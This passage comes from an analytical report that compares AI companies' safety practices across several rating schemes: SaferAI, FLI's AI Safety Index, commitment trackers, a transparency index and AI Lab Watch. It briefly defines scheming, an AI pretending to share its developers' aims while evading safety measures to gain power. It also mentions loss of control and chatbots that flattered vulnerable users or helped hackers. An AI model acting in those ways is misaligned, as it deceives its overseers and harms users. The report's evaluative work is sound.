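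If that is right, the companies differ most in practices they could easily copy and least in those nobody yet knows how to carry out. Their plans for keeping control of a model that resists oversight are especially thin. OpenAI scores highest at 30%, and the median is 6%. No company scores above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has thought of yet. These shared gaps are a reason to expect the companies' failures to be correlated.

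All of these scores are also based on what a company has written down. A company could score well for having capability thresholds but set them too high to catch a dangerous model in time. It could promise outside audits and hire auditors who don't know what to look for. SaferAI's method can't detect either problem, because its criteria cover whether a process exists and how fully the company describes it, not whether the process works.

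Turning the scores into probabilities of catastrophe therefore takes some guesswork. One generous assumption is that a framework removes a share of the risk equal to its score. Anthropic would then be left with 66% of the original risk and xAI with 84%, making xAI about 1.3 times as dangerous. Under the earlier assumption about the acceptable level of risk (anywhere from 0.1% to 50%, spread evenly over orders of magnitude), the chance that it falls between the two companies' risk levels is about 4%. If risk were instead inversely proportional to the score, xAI would be about twice as dangerous and the chance would be 12%. The true relationship could be much steeper than either, for example if only the better company has a provision that prevents the one launch that would cause a catastrophe.

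### The peer ceiling

Stelling and colleagues also calculate a "peer ceiling", which is the total a company would get if it matched the highest score among the twelve companies on each criterion. The peer ceiling is 54%, three times the median.

The study's discussion and conclusion give a different figure, 51%. The difference comes entirely from risk analysis, where the ceiling is 39% in the main results but 28% in the discussion. The detailed scores support 39%. The 28% figure matches OpenAI's score, the highest of any single company on risk analysis, whereas the ceiling should combine the best provisions of all the companies.

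Anthropic's framework scores highest, 18 points above xAI's, the lowest of the five. By this measure, Anthropic could gain 20 points by adopting the best parts of the other frameworks, slightly more than xAI would gain by matching Anthropic. A hypothetical company that combined the best parts of them all would still be 46 points short of full marks.

Some of the best provisions come from companies not at the frontier. Companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI earned the top score on 24 of the 65 criteria. Amazon has the most detailed security measures. The chipmaker NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, has a management committee for AI risk and promises annual external audits.

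These examples show that a company can put such promises in writing, but doing so may be easier when nobody expects it to build a dangerous model soon. Stelling and colleagues raise this possibility, and they disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. G42 came third overall with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and several of its provisions help set the ceiling. Its scores may be fair, since the reasoning behind each one is public, but a company that had help from the graders would be expected to do well on their criteria.

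### Why Meta edges out Google DeepMind

Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind is surprising, because rankings that look at more than frameworks, such as the Future of Life Institute's, put DeepMind ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute their result to wording. Meta commits more explicitly to modeling how its systems could cause harm, and it publishes scenarios, including one that describes an automated attack on a company's fully patched computer network and the abilities a model would need to carry it out. Meta scored 41% for this modeling, compared with 13% for DeepMind. Meta also describes how it would look for new dangers after release, while DeepMind more often uses phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary".

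Meta's lead over DeepMind is only about three quarters of a point before rounding, though, and it depends on one criterion. Meta scores 75% for describing its risk tolerance in words and DeepMind scores 10%, a difference worth 1.5 points. If DeepMind added a list of the outcomes it considers intolerable, it would probably pass Meta without changing how it tests or protects its models. DeepMind already scores better on risk treatment, and it scores 75% to Meta's 25% on how well its framework covers the known kinds of risk.

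The grading of hedged wording is also uneven. The phrase quoted above comes from a passage about revising safeguards after release. DeepMind got 75% for that passage on monitoring whether safeguards keep working, the highest score of any company on that criterion.

DeepMind's framework used to be more specific. An earlier version named three internal councils that review safety decisions, while the current one refers to an "appropriate governance function". The earlier version also set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, and the current one omits the number. The councils may well still meet and staff may still use the number, but outsiders can no longer check this, so SaferAI lowered the framework's scores.

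### When the documents change

xAI provides the clearest example of a company rewriting its promises. Its draft framework, from February 2025, contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework came out in August without them. Stelling and colleagues don't claim that xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had crossed them, and a company can have good reasons to drop a badly chosen number. But xAI gave no explanation, so an outsider can't tell a correction from a retreat.

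xAI weakened other commitments in the same revision. In February it committed to having external red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) test its safeguards. In the August version, xAI says only that it may give vetted red teams unredacted versions of its publications. It also replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it "may" do so.

METR's December 2025 count still lists xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, because the final framework refers to "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize". Checking only whether a framework includes thresholds can easily miss a change like this. xAI's graded score also barely moved. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that SaferAI had published an earlier round of scores, also based on 65 criteria, in July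 2025, a month before xAI's final framework. xAI scored 18% in that round and 16% in the later study.

The other scores were almost the same in both rounds. In July 2025 Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%. Anthropic and DeepMind had scored higher in SaferAI's first round, in October 2024, but that round covered all of a company's public documents, including system cards and research papers. The later rounds covered only frameworks, so the drop doesn't show that either company became less careful. SaferAI narrowed the scope partly because large companies publish more, which could unfairly favor them.

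A company may also break its commitments, and a score based only on its framework would not reflect this. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite having promised to share test results. Such a score can also be too low for a careful company that promises little.

Anthropic's 34% is also out of date, because it is for version 2.2 of the company's policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced on 24 February 2026. The new version drops the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. According to Williams and Freund, it also turns some safeguards, including a high level of security for model weights, into recommendations for the whole industry. In exchange, Anthropic promises regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a detailed list of non-binding safety goals. Williams and Freund stress that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place.

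SaferAI gave Anthropic 50% for its pause policy under the old version of its framework. If the new version received zero for this policy and all other scores stayed the same, Anthropic's total would fall by 1.6 points and OpenAI would rank first. Credit for the new risk reports might offset some of that loss. The other companies' scores may also be out of date. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that five leading developers had published or updated fuller frameworks, though it still considered them weak on enforcement.

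Several of these policies also tie a company's own standards to its competitors'. In the version of its policy that SaferAI graded, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer built equally dangerous models without them. It added that it would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI has a similar clause. Google DeepMind's policy lets it consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. Meta's highest threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model no longer meets it once a rival's model can do the same thing.

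With such clauses, the least careful company's decisions can lower the standards of the others, and the differences between frameworks could shrink just when a race gets close. Anthropic's 2026 version adds a clause that works in the other direction, in which the company promises to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective than its own and it can adopt them at a similar cost.

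## Grades from the AI Safety Index's expert panel

A framework score leaves out anything a company does but hasn't written into its framework. The AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute has published four times since December 2024, uses a wider range of evidence, including system cards, safety research, news reports, lawsuits and the companies' answers to a survey. Outside experts review this evidence and give the companies letter grades like those in American schools. The institute hopes that making companies easy to compare will create "reputational pressure" on them to improve.

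### How the panel grades

For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators. Each indicator covers one practice, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards. The indicators form six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers tests of current models for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders.
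- Current harms (9) covers safety benchmarks, watermarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4) covers the published policy, under the same four headings that SaferAI uses.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, monitoring of models inside the company, safety research, and support for outside researchers.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
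- Information sharing (10) covers openness about how models should behave, voluntary commitments, incident reports and positions on AI regulation.

The staff collect the evidence, and seven reviewers assign the grades. In 2026 the reviewers included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each reviewer grades only the domains they know well, giving every company one letter grade per domain, and decides how much each indicator counts.

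To keep standards consistent, the Future of Life Institute describes what each letter grade means. A safety framework earns an A if it is comprehensive, with clear thresholds and strong accountability. It earns a C if it outlines risks and safeguards but lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance, and an F if it isn't credible at all. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F. It then averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and averages the six domain scores.

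Each domain therefore makes up a sixth of the total, regardless of how many indicators it has or how much it matters for catastrophic risk. A company's plan for controlling superhuman AI is one of four indicators in its domain, so it makes up about 4% of the total if reviewers weight the four equally. The indicators for watermarks and privacy together make up almost as much.

The panel also holds every company to the same standard, regardless of what it can build. While preparing the first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the Future of Life Institute's staff considered giving a bonus of a third of a point to companies with far fewer employees or much weaker models. They dropped the idea for simplicity, and the bonus would not have changed the ranking.

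### The July 2026 grades

| | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
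| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute's written summary contradicts this table in two places, and the table is more likely to be right. The summary gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but OpenAI's score of 2.28 is below the 2.3 needed for a C+ on the institute's scale. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* also reported a C. The summary lists C- as the highest grade for existential safety, but no company in the table got above a D+.

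The reviewers credited the three leading companies with documented testing, relatively detailed frameworks and a record of safety research, but they did not think any company had a credible plan for controlling the systems it is building. They also found that executives at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI sounded more reassuring in public than their companies' commercial and political conduct justified. In the institute's view, this makes stated commitments an unreliable guide to what companies do.

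xAI's seventh place is partly misleading. It did better than Z.ai and Alibaba on risk assessment and on safety frameworks, and all three got an F for existential safety. xAI ranks below them mainly because of current harms, where the reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to produce child sexual abuse images on a large scale. That is a serious failure of safeguards, and it may say something about how the company would handle worse dangers. But someone who cares only about preparation for catastrophe would put xAI ahead of both Chinese companies.

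### Where the companies differ most

The institute published only letters for the domains in this edition. Converting them back to numbers gives a rough spread for each domain:

| | All nine companies | Gap | Leading three | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | B to F | 3.0 | B to C- | 1.3 |
| Current harms | B- to F | 2.7 | B- to C | 0.7 |
| Safety frameworks | B- to F | 2.7 | B- to C | 0.7 |
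| Information sharing | B+ to D- | 2.6 | B+ to B- | 0.6 |
| Risk assessment | C+ to F | 2.3 | all C+ | 0 |
| Existential safety | D+ to F | 1.3 | D+ to D | 0.3 |

Grades vary most in governance, both across the nine companies and among the leaders. This matches SaferAI's results, in which governance also accounted for much of Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind. In risk assessment, the reviewers thought that OpenAI tested for the broadest range of dangers and that Google DeepMind reported its tests in slightly less detail, but the differences were too small to change their letter grades.

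The previous edition, from December 2025, has exact scores for each domain. Anthropic was 0.59 points ahead of Google DeepMind overall, and about 70% of that lead came from governance and information sharing. On the three domains that deal most directly with catastrophic risk (risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety), Anthropic averaged 2.35, OpenAI 2.18 and Google DeepMind 2.09, a gap of only 0.26 between first and third. xAI averaged 1.03 on the same three, which put it 1.32 points behind Anthropic, only slightly less than its overall gap of 1.50.

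Governance matters for preventing catastrophe because someone has to be able to act on a bad test result. Information sharing matters less directly. A company that publishes its chatbot's instructions and supports state AI laws may be more careful in general, but neither practice would stop a dangerous model from getting out. The index therefore shows the three leaders far ahead of everyone else in preparing for catastrophe, but close to one another.

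### The narrow spread in existential safety

The companies differ least on existential safety, the domain that deals most directly with catastrophic risk. Six of the nine got an F. According to the reviewers, even the leaders had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored higher only because they had published more relevant research and done more for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

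The companies may really be alike here because nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than people. That would fit SaferAI's low scores for plans to do so. If that is the reason, the choice of developer makes little difference to this danger.

But a strict grading scale would produce the same pattern. In a statement accompanying the December 2025 edition, Russell said he wants proof that companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. He said companies instead admit that the risk could be one in ten or even one in three (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

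Suppose a reviewer gave an A for a risk of one in a hundred million and an F for one in three, and spaced the grades in between evenly over orders of magnitude. A developer with a 5% risk would then score only 0.4 points higher than one with a 30% risk, or about one step on the letter scale. By the earlier calculation, however, that difference in risk has a 29% chance of making the developer decisive. Similar grades from a strict panel therefore don't show that the companies' risks are similar.

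The extra credit for research could also be misplaced. One reviewer objected to relying mainly on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, because "detection is not prevention". The panel's comments include a similar complaint about alignment, the training of a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. Some of the worst harms so far have come from chatbots that flattered vulnerable users or helped hackers, and these models arguably did what people asked too well. If these criticisms are right, the leaders' research may reduce risk less than their grades suggest.

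The grades also reflect a company's precautions but not how dangerous its next system will be. Reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the best grades in this domain, as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. Mistral has an F, but over the next year it may pose less risk of losing control of its AI than either of them, because it can't build comparable systems.

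In a comment on risk assessment, one reviewer accused companies of "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when, in the Future of Life Institute's paraphrase, the differences are marginal for the largest risks. This fits the grades of the three leaders in the domain, which all got a C+, but not those of the other companies. Meta got a D+, xAI a D- and the other four an F. The published summary includes no numbers to support the remark and doesn't specify which risks the reviewer meant. Another panel comment lists psychosis, suicide and cyberattacks among the "largest realized risks", so the reviewer may not have meant loss of control over AI.

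### Changes since 2024

| | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
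| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| *First to third* | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The three leaders seem to be converging while xAI falls further behind. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the gap between first and third place narrowed from 0.88 to 0.65 points, and xAI's score fell from 1.23 to 0.65. xAI was half a point behind Google DeepMind in July 2025 and 1.36 points behind a year later.

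The scores converged only in the December 2025 edition, when Google DeepMind gained 0.32 points and Anthropic 0.03. Some of Google DeepMind's gain probably reflects better practice or at least better documents. The reviewers praised its updated safety framework for covering more dangers. The company also answered the survey in December after ignoring it in July, which gave the reviewers more information.

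But just over half of the convergence came from governance and information sharing, and the Future of Life Institute had moved an indicator from the first to the second. In July 2025, lobbying on AI regulation was one of five governance indicators. The reviewers gave it a lot of weight, and according to the institute they marked Google DeepMind down for opposing safety laws and credited Anthropic for partly endorsing one. In December, policy engagement was instead one of ten information-sharing indicators. Anthropic's governance score dropped from 3.7 to 2.8 and Google DeepMind's rose from 1.0 to 1.8, which could have happened without much change in either company's governance.

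xAI's fall also has more than one cause. The institute added serious incidents and military use to the current harms domain in 2026, and xAI was vulnerable on both. But it already had only 0.57 points in that domain, so even a drop to zero would have cost it just 0.1 of the 0.52 points it lost overall after December. Between about half and three quarters of the loss came from governance and information sharing, the two domains in which its silence on the survey probably hurt most. In December, the reviewers had learned about xAI's whistleblowing rules only from its survey answers.

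Answering the survey has helped xAI before. In 2024, the institute asked whether the company had an internal audit team to check its risk management. xAI's respondent said he went "to various random meetings to see what's happening". The panel gave xAI an F for governance. But it gave the company 2.23 points for transparency and communication, the highest score of any company, compared with Anthropic's 1.63. The reviewers liked xAI's support for a California safety bill and its openness about extreme risks. Companies that refused to take part lost a grade step in the same domain that year.

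Changes in the panel add some noise to the scores. Only four reviewers have served on all four editions: Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur. If seven people graded every domain and one were replaced by someone who graded a full letter lower, every company's score would fall by 0.14 points. The three leaders' scores changed by less than that between December 2025 and July 2026, so those changes mean very little. OpenAI's drop from C+ to C was a loss of 0.03 points.

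A stricter panel might also explain why the leaders now tie on risk assessment. In December 2025, Anthropic had 3.18 points in that domain, OpenAI 3.00 and Google DeepMind 2.68. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had fallen below 2.7. Yet the reviewers' main complaints hardly changed. In both editions, they faulted the companies for running no trials with human participants and for lacking truly independent review.

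Whether the industry is diverging depends on which companies one compares. In the December 2025 edition, third place's lead over fourth grew from 0.53 to 0.91 points, which fits Cumming's headline that the top performers were widening the gap. Over the same months, the gap between the best and worst of the six companies graded in every edition shrank from 2.02 to 1.57, but it was back at 2.01 by July 2026. The gap between first and last in the whole index is even less useful for comparison, because Mistral joined in 2026 and ranked last.

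### Objections to the index

Reviewers choose their own weights, so two who agree on every fact about a company can still give it different grades. In July 2025 one reviewer put most weight on safeguards and governance when grading frameworks, reasoning that understanding a risk matters little if nobody has the power to act on it. Reviewers also disagree about what missing evidence means. When grading governance in 2026, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. The institute acknowledges a tension between using experts' judgment and keeping their grades consistent, and offers the written scales as a partial remedy.

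The institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagree. Three Cs average the same as a B, a C and a D, although the second result is much less certain. OpenAI's lead of 0.27 points over Google DeepMind could reflect a view shared by all the reviewers or the strong opinion of one or two. The institute does publish the evidence sheets, the survey answers and some anonymous reviewer comments. Outsiders can therefore regrade the companies from the same evidence, but they cannot calculate a margin of error for the published scores.

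A more political objection is that the grader also campaigns on AI policy. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organized a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is controllable and has public support. In February 2026, it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Since December 2025, the index has included an indicator for whether a company has endorsed the superintelligence statement. Including this indicator looks bad but has little effect on the overall score, since with equal weights inside the domain, the difference between an A and an F on it is worth about 0.07 points.

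The choice of reviewers could matter more. Axios noted that several of them share serious concerns about advanced AI. Krueger, for example, called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment for the Future of Life Institute's page on the 2026 edition. The institute says it selects people for their expertise and for having no conflicts of interest, and in 2024 it favored academics over industry staff to avoid such conflicts. This guards against financial bias, but the panelists could still mostly agree with one another.

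A panel of worried experts will probably grade every company harshly, which affects the scores more than the ranking. The ranking could change where reviewers reward political positions. They gave Anthropic credit for supporting state AI laws and marked down OpenAI and Google DeepMind for opposing them, but a company may oppose a particular bill for reasons unrelated to how carefully it tests its models.

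Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalizes companies that release open-weight models, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. Reviewers have criticized other companies for releasing weights, but open weights don't explain most of Mistral's grades. The company could still publish a safety framework and test its models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them, and the panel failed it in both domains. Z.ai has also released model weights, and it scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

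### Chinese companies

The index was not originally designed for the legal system Chinese developers work under, and in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute described its own method as "rather Western-centric". The index rewards companies for regulating themselves and for publishing what they do. Both are less common in China, where the government already regulates generative AI. Public chatbots there must pass a security assessment under government supervision, and a company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover.

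Some developers in China may also report safety work to officials without publishing it. Z.ai told the institute in 2024 that it shared its risk assessment results with the government and gave officials free access to its models. An index that relies mostly on public documents can easily miss such reporting.

In the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute began giving reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese laws, standards and drafts for each domain, and Zeng joined the panel. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and Z.ai's from 0.62 to 1.12. By July 2026 they had fallen to 0.47 and 0.88, even though reviewers still received the summaries and Zeng was still on the panel. This drop weakens the case that the scores before December 2025 had been unfair. Changes at DeepSeek alone can't easily explain swings of more than half a point in a few months, and these swings make its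 exact score less trustworthy than the leaders' scores.

The legal difference does less to excuse low grades on catastrophic risks. The institute lists binding Chinese rules on matters such as labels for AI-generated content, but it found no binding national rule on frontier risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. A Chinese company with an F for risk assessment may have run tests that it showed only to officials, but apparently no national law required it to run them.

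## Scorecards of kept promises and disclosure, and how far ratings agree

An AI Safety Index grade covers so much that readers can't tell whether a company broke a promise, disclosed little about its work or did little safety work. Other researchers have measured narrower things, such as whether companies kept their commitments to a government or how much they publish about their models. If these measures rank companies in the same order as the Index's expert panel, the ranking is less likely to reflect only that panel's preferences.

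### Promises to the White House

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included attacking their own models to find dangerous behavior, sharing information about risks with the government and each other, protecting model weights, and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the sixteen companies had kept their commitments.

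They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and accepted only material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every case. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with the whole team.

The mean score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%. The top six are also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety. The other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership helped companies earn one of the 30 points, for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, but that point explains little of the gap between members and the rest. xAI has no score because it was not a signatory.

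OpenAI leads Anthropic by one indicator, and the lead comes from a category unrelated to catastrophic risk. OpenAI got two of the three points for helping with society's greatest challenges, and Anthropic got none. Those points cover research on problems such as climate change, training for workers and students, and public education about AI. Without those three indicators, Anthropic would lead 24 points to 23.

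Google scored close behind Anthropic and OpenAI overall, but well behind them on the twelve indicators most closely tied to preventing a catastrophe. These cover attacks on the company's own models, information sharing, protection of model weights and rewards for reporting flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI each satisfied eleven of the twelve, Google seven and Meta six. Google did best on the other eighteen indicators, satisfying sixteen.

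Some points were easy to get. Companies that make no images or audio received full marks for watermarking. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct contradicted it, because the original promise was too vague to support a stricter test.

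A zero means that the search found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Companies averaged just 17% on protecting model weights, for example, but some may have good reasons to keep their security measures secret. The study also can't show that the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better.

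### Promises made in Seoul

The safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit are easier to check, because companies promised to publish a framework by a deadline. That deadline was 10 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. Nine days later, the Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the sixteen signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

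METR's list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* included policies from ten of the sixteen companies by December 2025. The six without one were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Z.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The list includes Meta and xAI, although The Midas Project had judged that they fell short. Whether a company kept its Seoul promise therefore depends on whether any policy is enough or the policy must contain everything the company agreed to.

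### The transparency index

Other research measures how much companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 items of information about their main model. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as training data, computing power and cost; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 concern its use after release.

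Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers used an AI search agent to help compile reports for the other six, including Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. They then sent every company its draft scores and gave it a week to respond.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave developers an average score of 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's three editions. Anthropic did best among the frontier developers with 46, followed by Google, which scored between Anthropic and Amazon's 39. OpenAI scored between Amazon and DeepSeek, which got 32. Alibaba got 26 and xAI 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports scores of 31 for Meta and 18 for Mistral.

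IBM had published no safety framework by the end of 2025, despite promising one in Seoul, yet it scored twice as high as Anthropic on transparency. Most of the difference comes from the 34 items on what went into the model. IBM disclosed all of them, while Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI disclosed at most three each. IBM even published an estimate that one of its Granite models cost about $10 million to build. Frontier developers have more to lose from this kind of openness, because lists of training data could help copyright holders who are suing them and details about computing power could help their competitors. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses.

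Knowing where a company got its training data, or how much water its data centers used, tells a reader little about catastrophic risk. Seventeen of the 100 items are closer to the subject. They cover risks, safeguards built into the model, and monitoring after release:

| | Items disclosed, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 |
| Anthropic | 11 |
| Google | 6 |
| Mistral | 4 |
| Meta | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 2 |
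| Alibaba | 0 |
| xAI | 0 |

OpenAI moves from third place among these developers to first, and Google drops to about half the level of the two leaders. The White House study found the same pattern. But both findings rest on evidence from 2025 or earlier, and by July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's panel gave all three companies the same grade for risk assessment.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, though much of this could be due to a stricter test. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, and 55 were new. The largest drops, Meta's from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, look more like real changes in behavior. Stanford HAI points out that Meta published no technical report for its main model, Llama 4.

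The effort a company puts into responding to its draft scores also affects its final score. Companies gained 9.7 points on average after they saw their draft scores and responded, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is between 7 and 14 points, so a careful response can raise a company's score by about as much as the gap between two leading developers.

### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who worries about AI causing an existential catastrophe, built a scorecard with much less room for unrelated virtues. He announced it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* and later rewrote it from scratch. It lists actions that companies could take against extreme risks, groups them into seven categories, and weights each category by its importance for safety and by how much the available evidence reveals. These were the scores on AI Lab Watch in July 2025, in percent:

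| | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27 | 44 | 29 | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| Preventing scheming | 21 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Boosting safety research | 14 | 68 | 56 | 37 | 28 | 0 |
| Preventing misuse | 12 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8 | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 |
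| Planning | 6 | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Overall** | | **27** | **21** | **17** | **5** | **3** |

No company scored above 8% on either scheming or extreme security, two categories that together make up a third of the total weight. Scheming is when an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while working around their safety measures to gain power. Extreme security means protecting a model even from the most capable state hackers. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers also found the companies similarly weak on plans for keeping control of advanced AI.

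The ranking depends partly on how the categories are weighted. Google DeepMind is ahead of OpenAI because of its published research and its planning, which together account for a fifth of the total. Without those two categories, OpenAI would be slightly ahead. Meta's 5% comes almost entirely from its published research, and it scored 1% or less on risk assessment, misuse, security and information sharing.

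Stein-Perlman wrote on the site that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers" and that the scores and weights were mostly judgment calls. In the discussion of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, his announcement of the new version, one reader asked why a site whose author disliked the numbers had so many of them, and another asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. He replied that the numbers conveyed real information and were better than any available substitute.

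That defense is reasonable for comparisons within a row. Anthropic scored 44% for risk assessment and Meta scored 1%, which reflects a big difference in published testing even if nobody can say what 44% of ideal risk assessment looks like. The defense is weaker for the total, which depends on weights that one person chose. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so the scorecard does not cover the models and policies of 2026.

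### How closely the ratings agree

Four of the ratings cover the same five American developers, and the White House study covers four of them:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 (points) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 (%) | 34 | 33 | 20 | 21 | 16 |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 (%) | 27 | 17 | 21 | 5 | 3 |
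| Wan and colleagues, December 2025 (of 100) | 46 | 32–39 | 39–46 | 31 | 14 |
| Wang and colleagues, end of 2024 (%) | 80 | 83 | 77 | 67 | – |

Spearman's rank correlation is a standard way to compare two such orders. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. If d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies, the formula is

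1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The July 2026 index and SaferAI's scores rank the companies in the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places, giving a Spearman correlation of 0.9. The July 2026 index also has a correlation of 0.9 with both AI Lab Watch and the transparency index, which differ from it only in ranking Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI. AI Lab Watch and the transparency index rank the companies identically, but each has a correlation of only 0.7 with SaferAI. Across the four companies in the White House study, the study's correlation with the other ratings ranges from 0.4 to 0.8.

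Comparing two rankings of only five companies can't prove much. There are 120 ways to order five companies, and five of those have a rank correlation of at least 0.9 with any given order, so two unrelated rankings would agree this well about 4% of the time. They would have a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time.

Swapping two companies in a ranking can also change the correlation a lot. The December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, published in the same month as SaferAI's study, placed xAI slightly ahead of Meta. Using that edition instead of the July 2026 one lowers the correlation with SaferAI from 0.9 to 0.7. The higher figure compares ratings published seven months apart, and part of xAI's fall between the two editions was probably due to its failure to answer a survey.

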